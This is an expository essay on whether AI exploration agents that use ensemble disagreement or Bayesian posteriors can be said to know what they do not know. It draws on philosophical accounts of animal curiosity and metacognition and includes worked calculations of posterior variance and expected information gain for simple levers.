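# Whether ensemble disagreement and Bayesian uncertainty give an agent awareness of its own ignorance

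## The question and the concepts it needs

Uncertainty-driven exploration is a family of machine learning methods. An agent, which is a program that learns by trial and error, computes a measure of how uncertain its predictions are and seeks out situations where that measure is high. The measure usually comes from ensemble disagreement or a Bayesian posterior. Ensemble disagreement is how far the predictions of several separately trained models differ on the same input. A Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible settings of its model after seeing data. Engineers often say that these agents know what they do not know. Philosophers and psychologists who study self-knowledge in people and animals use those words more strictly, and it is an open question whether any of these agents meets their standard.

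In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) put a simulated ant-like robot in a U-shaped maze with no reward to find. Their system, MAX, trains several models on different samples of the ant's past experience, and each model predicts where a given movement will lead. In the stretch the ant has already walked, the models have plenty of data and make similar predictions. Past the bend they have little or none, and their predictions differ widely. MAX plans a route toward this disagreement, and as the models retrain on what the ant meets there, the area of disagreement moves further along the maze. Within 40 episodes, about 12,000 steps, the ant had reached the far end, while agents that responded to novelty only after encountering it were around the halfway point.

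Some researchers would say that the ant knew which part of the maze it did not know. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) begins from the claim that intelligent agents "need to know what they don't know". In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) wants models that acknowledge their limitations so that, for instance, a diagnostic system could hand a doubtful case to a doctor. Saying that an agent knows what it doesn't know is harmless as shorthand for "produces a useful estimate of uncertainty", and in that sense it seems true of MAX in that maze. But a reader who takes it literally will credit the agent with self-knowledge and expect it to hold back or ask for help, and a good exploration score does not show that it will do either.

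### What such an agent consists of

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model, in which an agent keeps an internal state and uses a rule, called its policy, to turn that state into an action. The environment returns an observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learning means finding a policy that brings the highest expected total reward.

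This works badly when rewards are rare. If the only reward is at the far end of the maze, an agent that moves at random may never reach it, and until it does it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching states that are novel or about which the agent is highly uncertain. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to multiply the bonus by a scaling factor that may shrink over time and add the result to the environment's reward. If the bonus is 0.8 and the factor is 0.5, the agent receives 0.4 for reaching a corridor that has no environmental reward. The maze experiment had no environmental reward anywhere, so only the bonus guided the agent.

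The remaining part is the model, which predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. His proposal does not cover how good the model is, which is the question in dispute here. Disagreement bonuses are still in use and still competitive. When Keller and colleagues compared 24 ways of driving exploration without a task, disagreement was among the best on a suite of 25 simulated movement tasks. The ordering changed in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, where a plain bonus for prediction error excelled.

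### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some failures to predict are not worth exploring, because more data would not help. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses an unfamiliar coin to separate two reasons why the next flip is hard to predict. The first is chance, which makes the flip unpredictable even to someone who knows the coin is fair. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it remains however much anyone learns. The second is that the coin may be biased, and someone who has flipped it four times has little idea what the bias is. This uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from lack of data, and a thousand flips would remove most of it.

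An exploring agent needs to distinguish its own ignorance from randomness in its environment. If it earns a bonus whenever its prediction is wrong, it can keep earning that bonus forever by watching a television showing static. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) proposes basing the bonus on disagreement among an ensemble of models instead. Given enough samples of the static, each model should learn to predict the average picture. Their predictions of the next frame will all be wrong, but they will agree, so the bonus fades and the agent moves on.

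A single model's output often doesn't show whether its uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input or from missing data. Osband and colleagues imagine a network that looks at a drawing and gives even odds on whether a random person would call it a rabbit or a duck. The output is 0.5 whether people really do split evenly or everyone would say "duck" and the network has seen too few drawings to tell. The network's prediction of a second person's answer, after it learns the first person's, can separate the two cases. That prediction stays at 0.5 if the drawing is ambiguous, but may become nearly certain if the network merely lacks data. An ensemble can show the same difference. Five models that all give 0.5 suggest an ambiguous drawing, while a split between models that are sure of "rabbit" and models that are sure of "duck" suggests missing data. Some agents also compute expected information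 gain, which is how much an observation should reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters.

The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove should specify that the data must be of the right kind. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example, which can be restated with two levers. The left lever pays at random. The right lever either always pays or never does, depending on a hidden fact. An agent that pulls only the left lever, even a million times, stays exactly as uncertain about the right one, while one pull of the right lever would remove that uncertainty. An agent that chooses its own data can at least pull the other lever, provided that something in it prompts it to do so.

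### Ignorance, its effects and its representation

"It knows what it does not know" runs together three conditions that can occur separately.

Being ignorant is the easiest condition to meet because it requires no mechanism. At the start of the experiment, the ant has no information about the far arm of the maze, and neither does an ant that wanders at random.

An agent may also act differently because it is ignorant. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, a critique of research on self-knowledge in animals, describe a hungry bird that stores food. It searches its memory for the location of a stash but can't recall it. This failure prompts a state whose content is a question, *where food is*, and the bird goes foraging. Its ignorance affects what it does, because it would have flown to the stash if it had remembered the location. But on their account, the bird does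 not represent the fact that it has forgotten. They describe states like the bird's as "sensitive to salient forms of ignorance, but without representing ignorance".

Representing that one is ignorant is more demanding. It takes an internal state whose content is that something is not known.

The maze ant is ignorant, and its ignorance shapes its route. If its models had good data about the far arm, it would no longer be drawn there. The disputed question is whether the ant represents its ignorance. Unlike the bird, the ant has a number that links its lack of data to its movement. MAX computes this number explicitly and its planner takes it as input, so it is easy to point to the number as the place where the agent represents its ignorance.

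But the number can fall while the agent is still ignorant. *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) reports that in one ant maze run, the MAX ensemble's predictions grew more and more alike after about 2,000 steps. Its bonus declined and its exploration slowed, while a rival method's bonus stayed high as it went on finding new ground. This result fits either reading. If the number represents ignorance, it understated how ignorant MAX was. If ignorance only tends to cause the number, the causal link weakened, and nothing was misrepresented.

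### Representations of the world and of other representations

A representation is a state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it, as a map can put a harbour in the wrong bay. A first-order representation, such as the prediction that a lever will deliver a reward, is about the world. A metarepresentation, such as a state that represents this prediction as unreliable, is about another representation. Carruthers and Williams illustrate the difference with two thoughts. *The left-hand line is longer* is first-order, while *I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer* is higher-order, their term for a state that is about another state. A ruler is enough to check the first thought, but checking the second requires some investigation of the thinker.

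A third thought, *the left-hand line is probably longer*, falls between these two. It mentions only the lines, yet people tend to have it when they are unsure, so it could be a hedged description of the lines or a description of the person's evidence. Exploring agents are a hard case largely because their uncertainty estimates resemble this thought more than either of the other two.

A state that a system computes from another representation is not necessarily a metarepresentation. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, point out that every layer of a neural network transforms the output of the layer before it, so if this were enough, metarepresentation would be everywhere. For example, a network that turns an image into a list of edges and the edges into a list of shapes has two representations of the image but no representation of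 its own edge-detecting. An ensemble's disagreement is also computed from representations, and that alone cannot settle what the disagreement is about.

The other shortcut is to count any process that monitors or controls another as metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams reply that a metacognitive process has to be, in their phrase, not just above other processes but about them. Attention controls perception, but nobody thinks that attention is about perception. A background system in the brain also monitors what people perceive but are not attending to, and checks it for relevance. It appraises the content, such as a noise behind the door, rather than the perceiving of it.

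Carruthers and Williams allow that a creature might represent its own thoughts without representing them as thoughts, and so without a concept of belief. Similarly, someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks *that might be dangerous* can be thinking about a bear without thinking of it as a bear. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* draws a matching distinction between representing a representation and representing it *as* a representation. Even the weaker sense requires a state about the agent's own representations. A claim that an agent has metarepresentation should specify which sense is meant, because the stronger sense is much more demanding.

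Metacognition is a broader term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, such as when a reader judges that they haven't understood a chapter and rereads it. Authors disagree on whether this requires metarepresentation. Carruthers and Williams hold that it does. They follow the standard definition in human psychology, "thought about thought", and complain that many animal researchers have loosened the term. AI researchers use it more loosely still. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers on language models apply it to anything from well-calibrated confidence scores to a model's written comments on its own answers. It recommends asking in each case what the system monitors and whether the result controls what the system does next.

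Awareness of ignorance here means representing that one does not know something and using that representation. Whether the agent feels anything is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a metarepresentation of it. Kanai and colleagues, who work within that tradition, still do not equate a network's statistical confidence with what those theories describe. *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (Comstock 2019) treats as a problem the fact that some researchers think metacognition and consciousness can occur separately. We can ask what a disagreement score represents without resolving that dispute.

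### Two answers

One answer is that the uncertainty estimate is a metarepresentation. MAX computes its estimate by comparing its models' predictions with one another. If the models are trained on more data while the maze stays the same, the estimate falls, which suggests that it is about the models. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* argues similarly about prediction-error signals in the brain. It applies a theory on which a signal's content depends on what explains the success of the system using it, and concludes that an error signal is a metarepresentation because it concerns the content of an earlier prediction. Prediction error still depends partly on the world, since it compares a prediction with sensory input. Disagreement compares predictions only with other predictions, so anyone who accepts the argument for error signals has some reason to accept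 it for ensembles too.

The opposing answer is that the estimate is a first-order quantity, and only an observer who knows how MAX computes it interprets it as self-knowledge. The planner does not need this information. It receives a value for each move in each place and searches for the route with the highest total. Shyam and colleagues note that the number plays the same part in planning exploration as reward plays in an ordinary task, so the planner would treat the far arm the same way if its value came from cheese. On this view, the ant has something closer to *that corridor is worth visiting* than to *I do not know that corridor*, and it is in the same position as the food-storing bird. However, Carruthers and Williams were writing about monkeys and birds and never mention ensembles. Applying their conclusion to MAX requires an argument, because the bird's failed memory search need not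 leave any stored measure of how much the bird has forgotten, whereas MAX computes such a measure at every planning step.

Kanai and colleagues leave the matter open. They allow that estimating uncertainty could be seen as a form of metacognition, but add that networks compute confidence so easily that it is unclear whether confidence counts as a metarepresentation. Others use wording that fits both answers. *EUBRL (2025)*, which presents a Bayesian agent that seeks out epistemic uncertainty, defines that uncertainty as the "degree of unknownness" and also describes the world as epistemically uncertain from the agent's perspective. Unknownness could be a feature of a corridor, like its length, or a relation between the corridor and an agent that has not explored it. The answer may also differ between agents. The case for the first answer would be stronger for an agent that used its number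 to turn down a task or ask for directions, as well as to choose a corridor, than it is for the ant.

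## Deciding what would count as awareness of ignorance

Philosophers disagree about how much it takes for an agent to represent its own ignorance, mostly in work on animal curiosity. Curiosity begins with not knowing something and normally ends with finding it out, so a theory of curiosity has to explain how ignorance affects behaviour. The traditional answer is that a curious animal wants to know. Haziza (2022) defends a version of that answer, but also sets out the usual objection that a desire to know is a desire about one's own state of knowledge, and many animals seem curious without being able to think about what they know. Rat pups in a new maze, for example, run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners, much as the simulated ant headed for the stretch where its models' predictions differed.

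The debate supplies four standards, listed here roughly from weak to strong. The causal standard requires only that ignorance causes the behaviour. The signal standard requires a separate internal state that stands for ignorance. The procedural standard requires the agent to monitor its own thinking through cues and feelings. The self-attribution standard requires the agent to judge that it does not know, using a concept of knowledge.

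### Ignorance as a cause

Carruthers (2018) argued that curiosity is a basic attitude of questioning. A food-storing bird, for example, can have this attitude toward *where food is*. This desire-like state moves an animal to look, sniff or do whatever else tends to produce an answer, but the animal doesn't have to represent knowledge or the lack of it. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, quotes his comparison with fear: running away normally leads to safety, but a frightened animal doesn't have to represent safety.

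Carruthers argued that ignorance can cause a questioning state without anything representing the ignorance. He was replying to the objection that something has to start the questioning, and that the most likely trigger seems to be a judgement that one does not know. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a later paper that builds on his work, illustrates his reply with a chimpanzee. In its account, her brain contains accumulators, which are populations of neurons that each stand for one possible outcome and become more active as evidence for it comes in. The populations inhibit one another, and the first to reach a threshold determines which outcome she expects. When the alpha male grunts a threat at an adolescent, the population for *the alpha will win* reaches the threshold quickly and she loses interest. When the beta male threatens the alpha, the two populations inhibit each other enough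 that neither reaches the threshold. The outcome matters to her, so she forms the questioning state *who will win*, looks up and watches.

Every explicit representation in this story is about the fight. The chimpanzee watches because she cannot predict the result, but no part of her brain has the function of registering that she cannot. The paper adds that the stalemate "in effect" represents her ignorance implicitly, but that seems to be only another way of describing the stalemate.

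Carruthers offered this as an account of curiosity and denied that it involved metacognition. As a standard for awareness of ignorance, this causal standard is too weak, because a simple device can meet it. An ordinary thermostat does not, because it responds to the temperature and not to any lack of information about the temperature. But imagine a thermostat that keeps two tallies, one of readings that suggest the room is too cold and one of readings that suggest it is warm enough. It keeps taking readings until one tally leads the other by ten, and then it acts. Like the chimpanzee, it gathers more evidence because it does not have enough, but nobody would call it aware of not knowing the temperature. The causal standard is still a fair description of any agent whose lack of data changes what it does.

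### A separate signal

In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024, accepted 2021), Carruthers still holds that animals can be curious without any conception of minds, but he now thinks that metacognitive accounts of curiosity are partly right. He adds another accumulator to the competition, one that signals ignorance. It becomes active when the others do, gains strength as they fail to gain it, and starts curiosity if it reaches its threshold first.

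One argument for the extra accumulator is that curiosity often begins almost at once. If failure alone started it, the brain would have to wait for a time limit to run out before an attempt counted as a failure. Carruthers also cites experiments in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. Psychologists have modelled the answers successfully with a separate accumulator for *not a word*, which grows as recognition fails. Telling what one knows from what one does not looks like a similar problem.

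This is only suggestive. People in the word task have been told to answer "no" to some strings, so they have a reason to set up a process for that answer, whereas a cat in front of a strange object has no such instruction. A time limit could also be very short. Still, the modelling makes it plausible that a brain could contain such a signal and that the signal would need little machinery.

Another argument is that animals get better at satisfying hunger because eating is rewarding when they are hungry. If they also get better at satisfying curiosity, finding something out must trigger a reward, so the animal must somehow register that it has found something out. Nagel reports that Carruthers therefore credits curious animals with two signals, *not known* and *learning is happening*.

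Carruthers's main example, which Nagel quotes, is a cat facing a new mechanical toy. The toy's noise draws the cat's attention, but the cat doesn't recognise it. Its size and movement partly activate several familiar categories, each with its own actions: *mouse* with stalking and pouncing, *ball* with patting and chasing, and *paper on a string* with chasing and biting. The more weakly these are activated, the stronger another population becomes, and this population activates careful approach and investigation. It therefore carries the information that the cat does not know what the toy is. Carruthers concludes that it also represents this, because that information explains why the investigating behaviour has persisted and why it helps the cat.

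A cat with no concept of ignorance could still have a state about its own ignorance. The signal's correctness condition, which is what has to be the case for the signal to be accurate, helps explain how. *Mouse* is accurate only if the toy is a mouse, while the extra signal is accurate only if the cat doesn't know what the toy is, which is a fact about the cat. The cat would represent its ignorance without representing it as ignorance, much as someone who sees only a dark shape can think about a bear without recognising it as one. Philosophers call this representing something *de re*. A cat that represented its ignorance *as* ignorance might also realise that another cat doesn't know what the toy is, or remember having been ignorant yesterday.

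Carruthers's signal serves only to prompt investigation. He calls this "model-free" metacognition because it operates without even a simple model of anyone's mind. By 2022 he and David Williams had extended the idea to failed memory searches, which they took to involve a representation with the content *unknown*. They had earlier used a food-storing bird that cannot recall its stash as an example of ignorance having effects without being represented, but on the later view the bird seems to represent its ignorance.

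*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* drops the idea that curiosity contains a question and replaces it with urges to attend, approach or sniff, which the animal finds attractive in anticipation. It keeps the ignorance signal but treats it as a matter of degree, so the signal weakens gradually as a rat pup learns its maze. This makes the signal more like ensemble disagreement, which also shrinks gradually as data come in.

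The thermostat would also meet this standard if it had a third tally that rose whenever the other two were close and switched on a better sensor when it got high. The designer would have included this tally because it rises when the device has no answer, so by Carruthers's reasoning it represents that the temperature is not known. Carruthers might accept this, since he considers this form of metacognition innocent and expects to find it in very simple creatures. Still, the third tally would be so easy to build that the standard may be too weak. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, raises the same worry about brains. He argues that if representing one's own cognitive state is enough for metacognition even without concepts, then swatting flies and jumping rope will count, because the brain monitors and corrects its own processing in both.

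### Nagel's objections

Nagel holds that curiosity aims at knowledge, and she doubts that Carruthers's account can ensure that it does. Her most relevant objection is that if the signal grows when no category wins, it should fade when any category wins, even the wrong one. A cat that mistakes the toy for a mouse is no longer torn between categories, so its curiosity would end even though it does not know what the toy is. Nagel thinks Carruthers wavers between saying that knowledge satisfies curiosity and saying that belief is enough. She adds that becoming decisive is not much use to an animal unless it also tends to get things right.

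She suggests he could reply that natural selection will have favoured ways of investigating that usually improve accuracy, so an animal that sniffs and handles a thing until it has made up its mind will mostly end up with a true belief. This explains why the signal is useful, but not what it represents. If the signal means *not known*, it is inaccurate when it stops in the mistaken cat. If it means *not settled*, it is accurate, because the cat has settled on an answer, but then it does not represent ignorance.

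Carruthers has some reason to prefer *not known*. A cat that ended its hesitation by picking a category at random would gain nothing, so the behaviour survives because it brings knowledge. The ambiguity remains for an ensemble like MAX's, though, because its disagreement can fall while the agent is still ignorant.

Nagel's other objections are about when curiosity arises. Rats that have gone a day without food will explore fresh bedding before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified floor to reach a new area, so animals seem to seek out the unknown instead of waiting for an unrecognised object to turn up. A sealed envelope on the hall table looks the same after three days, yet curiosity about its contents keeps growing. Octopuses tow plastic toys across the surface of their tanks, which does not look like an innate or practised routine. Carruthers also holds that ignorance makes someone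 curious only if it bears on their goals or interests, but people left in a room with pens that might shock them will click the pens to find out, and Nagel doubts that they do this because they are interested in pens.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests some replies. It treats learning as rewarding in its own right, so a rat can find exploration attractive in advance, and people need not like pens to be curious about them. The urges it describes can be as general as getting closer to something, which leaves room for new movements. For curiosity with no outside trigger, the paper suggests that ideas arising in mind-wandering can set off the same competition, and that the ignorance signal sometimes beats every prediction. This could explain why someone keeps wondering about the envelope, but it is less clear why the curiosity should build. The paper concedes that spontaneous curiosity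 is harder for it to explain. These cases suggest that curiosity involves more than an ignorance signal, but they don't count against the signal as a standard, because an animal or machine that has one could still be representing its ignorance.

Nagel thinks the brain directly detects surprise, which usually marks a change in what the animal knows. Similarly, the neurons involved in thirst measure the concentration of ions, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. Such a measure is a proxy, and it misleads when it doesn't track its target. Ensemble disagreement is a proxy too, because the designer cares about the agent's ignorance.

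### Monitoring through feelings

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, requires more than a signal with a single function. She argues that one form of metacognition, which she calls procedural, needs no concepts of mental states. Her standard example is someone who feels that they know a name but cannot yet retrieve it. In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust argues that this feeling comes from cues the person is not aware of, including how many alternatives the question has brought up and how long it took for anything to come to mind. She rejects the idea that the person inspects their memory and finds the name there, or infers that it is there. The feeling itself is conscious, and it influences whether the person keeps trying.

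The cues become informative through experience. The brain compares how confident it was with how well the attempt turned out, and over time it gives more weight to cues that have gone with success. The thermostat's third tally, by contrast, rises and falls by a rule that stays the same no matter how often it produces misleading results.

Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, apply this approach to curiosity. They propose that two kinds of monitoring trigger it. The animal evaluates its own need for information, and it predicts how likely it is to gain a significant amount by exploring its surroundings. Agents that compute expected information gain have an obvious counterpart to the prediction. A counterpart to the evaluation of need is harder to find, because in most such agents the designer has decided beforehand that the agent should explore. *The Motoric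 Theory of Curiosity* accepts that animals have nonconceptual signals of their need for information, but it sees no reason to give feelings a basic role in explaining curiosity, except where people report being curious. It also doubts that such feelings are as widespread among animals as curiosity is.

Carruthers had objected that metacognition becomes a trivial notion if it includes monitoring without concepts. Proust replies that metacognition is something the whole agent does, and that it concerns activities such as remembering and seeking information. When the brain combines sight and touch, it takes account of how reliable each is, but it does so automatically, outside the agent's control. A metacognitive feeling is different because the agent can act on it or disregard it. The thermostat fails this test even with its third tally, because the tally can only switch on the second sensor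 and the thermostat has nothing to weigh against doing so.

The reply depends on the feelings being conscious, which makes the standard hard to apply to a machine. No accepted test shows whether a program feels anything, and whether an agent represents its ignorance was meant to be a separate question. A workable standard can keep the function Proust gives to feelings without requiring consciousness. She describes feelings as a common currency in which an animal can compare benefits, risks and confidence. A number can serve the same function if the agent as a whole can weigh it against other considerations and sometimes override it. Proust might not accept this substitute, but it preserves her distinction between a signal that an agent can use in its decisions and one that works like a reflex.

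The psychologist Josef Perner raises a different doubt, which Langland-Hassan thinks Proust has not answered. An animal that declines a hard problem may be responding to the problem's difficulty without being aware of its own uncertainty. Difficulty depends on who is attempting the problem, just as whether a room feels hot depends on who is in it, but someone who says "this room is hot" is not talking about their own mind.

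Proust cannot reply that the animal represents its own beliefs, because she denies that these feelings are metarepresentations. She thinks they reflect properties of the neural process that carries a thought, such as its speed, rather than the thought's content. Langland-Hassan objects that her model describes a computation, which could in principle run on something other than neurons, so it is a mistake to say that its later stages represent neural properties in particular. If he is right, a machine could have the same kind of monitoring, but it would still be unclear what the monitoring represents.

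An agent could meet either the signal standard or the procedural standard without meeting the other. If it had a state that represented its ignorance but drove only a single reflex, it would satisfy Carruthers's account of the signal but fail Proust's test. An agent that flexibly uses cues about its own processing could pass Proust's test without representing the content of any of its beliefs.

### Knowing that one does not know

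Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, starts from the idea that ignorance is a lack, whereas awareness of ignorance is an achievement. If being aware of something means knowing it, then awareness of ignorance is knowing that one does not know. For example, Sherlock Holmes examines a body, forms the description *the murderer of Smith*, and realises that he does not know whom it refers to. Inan stresses that Holmes is missing a person to fit the description, which is different from lacking the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether Jones did it.

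Several researchers propose a similar requirement for metacognition in general. Langland-Hassan attributes to Perner and to Carruthers the view that metacognition requires thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts of mental states. Carruthers can hold this about full metacognition and still accept the model-free signal as a much thinner kind. O'Neill (2025) describes an emerging view in psychology that a metacognitive judgement evaluates how plausible a proposition about one's own cognition is, given a model of oneself. This is close to Inan's requirement but emphasises having a self-model.

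The self-attribution standard seems to exclude infants. Proust notes that three-year-olds cannot reliably report what they do and do not know, and that developmental psychologists have traditionally dated the ability to read one's own mind to about the age of five. Inan points out that if curiosity always required awareness of ignorance, we might have been wrong to call infants and animals curious. To avoid this, Inan imagines a caveman with no language who has lost his axe. He can represent the axe and places, so he can have in mind something like *the location of Axe*. Not being able to fill in the location irritates him enough to make him search. He wants his axe, and he need not reflect on what he knows. Inan suggests that some may prefer to call this "proto-curiosity", and allows that infants and animals may have it too.

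Whether the exclusion is a fault depends on what one already thinks awareness is. Proust cites experiments in which children under two act on something like confidence in their own choices. Inan could accept those findings and still say that the children, like the caveman, are affected by their ignorance without being aware of it.

A bigger problem with the standard is how to test for it. Langland-Hassan asks what a creature can do by applying mental concepts to itself that it could not do with procedural abilities alone, and he finds no nonverbal experiment that isolates the difference. That leaves language as the main evidence, but a system can produce the right words without understanding them. The thermostat could display "temperature not known" whenever its third tally is high without gaining any grasp of what knowledge is.

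Langland-Hassan also proposes a way to connect the procedural and self-attribution standards. People can often find out what they believe about the weather by thinking about the weather rather than themselves. This method is harder to apply to ignorance, because no fact about the weather shows someone that she has no opinion on whether it is raining in San Francisco. But she can notice that the question is hard for her to answer, and follow a rule that takes her from *this question is very difficult* to *I do not know the answer*. Proust considers this kind of self-knowledge shallow. On Langland-Hassan's account, an agent with a good measure of difficulty would already have part of what it needs to attribute ignorance to itself, but would still lack the concept of not knowing and a rule for applying it.

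Eagerness to explore is also weak evidence that an agent is aware of its ignorance, and an agent that does not explore might still be aware of it. In Inan's examples, the caveman searches without being aware of his ignorance. A newspaper reader who sees a headline about the head of UEFA, European football's governing body, may realise that she does not know who that is but turn the page because she does not care.

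### Questions to put to a system

The signal standard is the natural minimum for saying that an agent represents its ignorance, because an agent that falls short of it has nothing that stands for the ignorance. To call the agent aware, it is reasonable to ask also for the flexible use that Proust describes, without requiring that the agent feel anything. The self-attribution standard is probably closest to what most people hear in "it knows what it does not know", so anyone who means something weaker would do better to choose other words. A reader who prefers a different standard will still need to ask much the same things about any given system:

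1. What is the state about? Its correctness condition might concern the environment, the agent's models or what the agent knows. The mistaken cat shows that behaviour alone may not decide between *not known* and *not settled*. Theories of content may help, such as Nicholas Shea's argument that the brain's reward prediction errors are metarepresentations.

2. What uses it? A planner might weigh the state against other things, or it might trigger one fixed response. If only an engineer ever reads it, it may be a good record of the agent's ignorance, but it gives the agent no awareness of anything.

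3. Can it be wrong, and does it track ignorance? If nothing would count as an error in the state, it does not represent anything. If errors are possible, the next thing to find out is how often the state is low when the agent is ignorant and high when it is not.

4. Does it guide more than one kind of behaviour? The thermostat's third tally switches on a sensor and does nothing else. A state that led an agent to ask for help or decline a task, as well as to explore, would be much harder to explain as a mere attraction to certain places.

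## Computing uncertainty from an ensemble or a posterior

Exploring agents calculate their uncertainty with either a posterior or an ensemble. Both methods are easiest to follow on a very small problem, such as a lever that either pays out or doesn't. The arithmetic is much the same for a robot, except that its models predict the next image or position instead of a payout.

### A posterior for two levers

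A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible setting of its model before the agent sees any data. For a lever, the setting is its long-run chance of paying, anywhere from 0 to 1, and an agent with no information can treat every value as equally likely. After each pull, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each setting by the chance that a lever with that setting would produce the observed result, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A win shifts probability toward higher settings, and a loss shifts it toward lower ones. The updated probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next pull.

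The posterior for a lever is always a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) is the posterior of an agent that started with no information and has seen *a* − 1 wins and *b* − 1 losses. To predict the next pull, the agent averages the chance of winning over all the settings, weighting each by its probability. This average is the predictive distribution, which for a lever is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the agent has pulled a new lever twice and won once, and has pulled an old lever 98 times and won 49 times. Its posteriors are Beta(2, 2) and Beta(50, 50), and it predicts a win with probability 0.5 on both. Entropy measures how unpredictable the result is:

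H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 1 bit, its maximum, so the next outcome is equally uncertain on both levers. An agent that used only this number would have no reason to prefer either lever.

The difference shows up in the spread of the posterior. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is *ab* / ((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)). That is 0.05 for the new lever and about 0.0025 for the old one. Many agents use expected information gain instead:

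expected information gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the agent's total uncertainty about the next pull. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the lever's exact setting, so it is the part due to chance. Subtracting it from the total gives the gain, which is the part that comes from not knowing the setting. For Beta(2, 2), the average entropy is 0.842 bits and the gain is 0.158 bits. For Beta(50, 50), they are 0.993 and 0.007 bits. The agent should therefore learn about 22 times as much from a pull of the new lever.

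The formula gives the expected gain in information, although it does not include the posterior after the pull. It works because, on average, the outcome would provide exactly as much information about the setting as the setting would provide about the outcome. This symmetry lets an agent calculate how much it can expect to learn from a pull without making it.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the amount of data. For a lever, their formula gives about 0.72 bits divided by the number of pulls, or 0.0074 bits after 98 pulls, which is close to the exact figure. Their proof assumes that one of the model's settings describes the true process. If the lever's odds drifted from day to day, no single setting would describe the lever, but the posterior would keep narrowing.

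### An ensemble for the same lever

In a neural network, the settings are the network's weights, of which there may be millions, and Bayes' rule calls for a sum over every combination of them. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so many designers use an ensemble instead:

1. Create several networks, often five, with different random starting weights.
2. Train them all to predict the results of the agent's actions from the experience it has collected. Some designers give each network its own random resample of that experience.
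3. Give every network the same situation and the same possible action.
4. Calculate how far their predictions differ, usually as a variance.

Suppose five networks predict that a lever will pay out with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, which average to a variance of 0.08. Some systems divide the total by four instead of five and get 0.10, which changes the scale but not the ranking of levers. The information gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction, 1 bit, minus the average entropy of the five separate predictions, 0.74 bits, or about 0.26 bits. If all five networks had predicted 0.5, the next pull would have been just as uncertain, but the variance and the information gain would both have been zero.

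| Source of the prediction | Predicted chance of a win | Uncertainty about the next pull | Variance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.05 | 0.158 bits |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.0025 | 0.007 bits |
| Networks at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 | 0.26 bits |
| Five networks at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |

The divided ensemble is about as uncertain as a Bayesian agent that has never pulled the lever. That agent's posterior has a variance of 0.083 and a gain of 0.28 bits.

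Variance and information gain do not always rank options in the same order. Two networks that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.01, as do two that predict 0 and 0.2, but the information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 bits for the second. Jain and Bates explain that the same spread gives more information when the true outcome is close to certain, because chance interferes less with learning. Two agents with identical networks could therefore choose different levers if their designers chose different formulas.

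### When an ensemble approximates a posterior

An ensemble's spread matches a posterior's only if something makes its members vary about as widely as the answers the data still allow. For example, five simple learners might each estimate a lever's chance of winning by dividing wins by pulls. After one win and one loss, all five predict 0.5, so they agree perfectly even though they have hardly any data.

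One remedy is resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap. Each learner draws two results at random from the two on record, with repeats allowed. On average, a quarter of the learners draw two wins and predict 1, a quarter draw two losses and predict 0, and the rest predict 0.5. Jain and Bates proved that, as data accumulate, the information gain calculated from bootstrapped models converges to the Bayesian value. The proof again requires a model that can describe the true process, along with some technical conditions on its smoothness.

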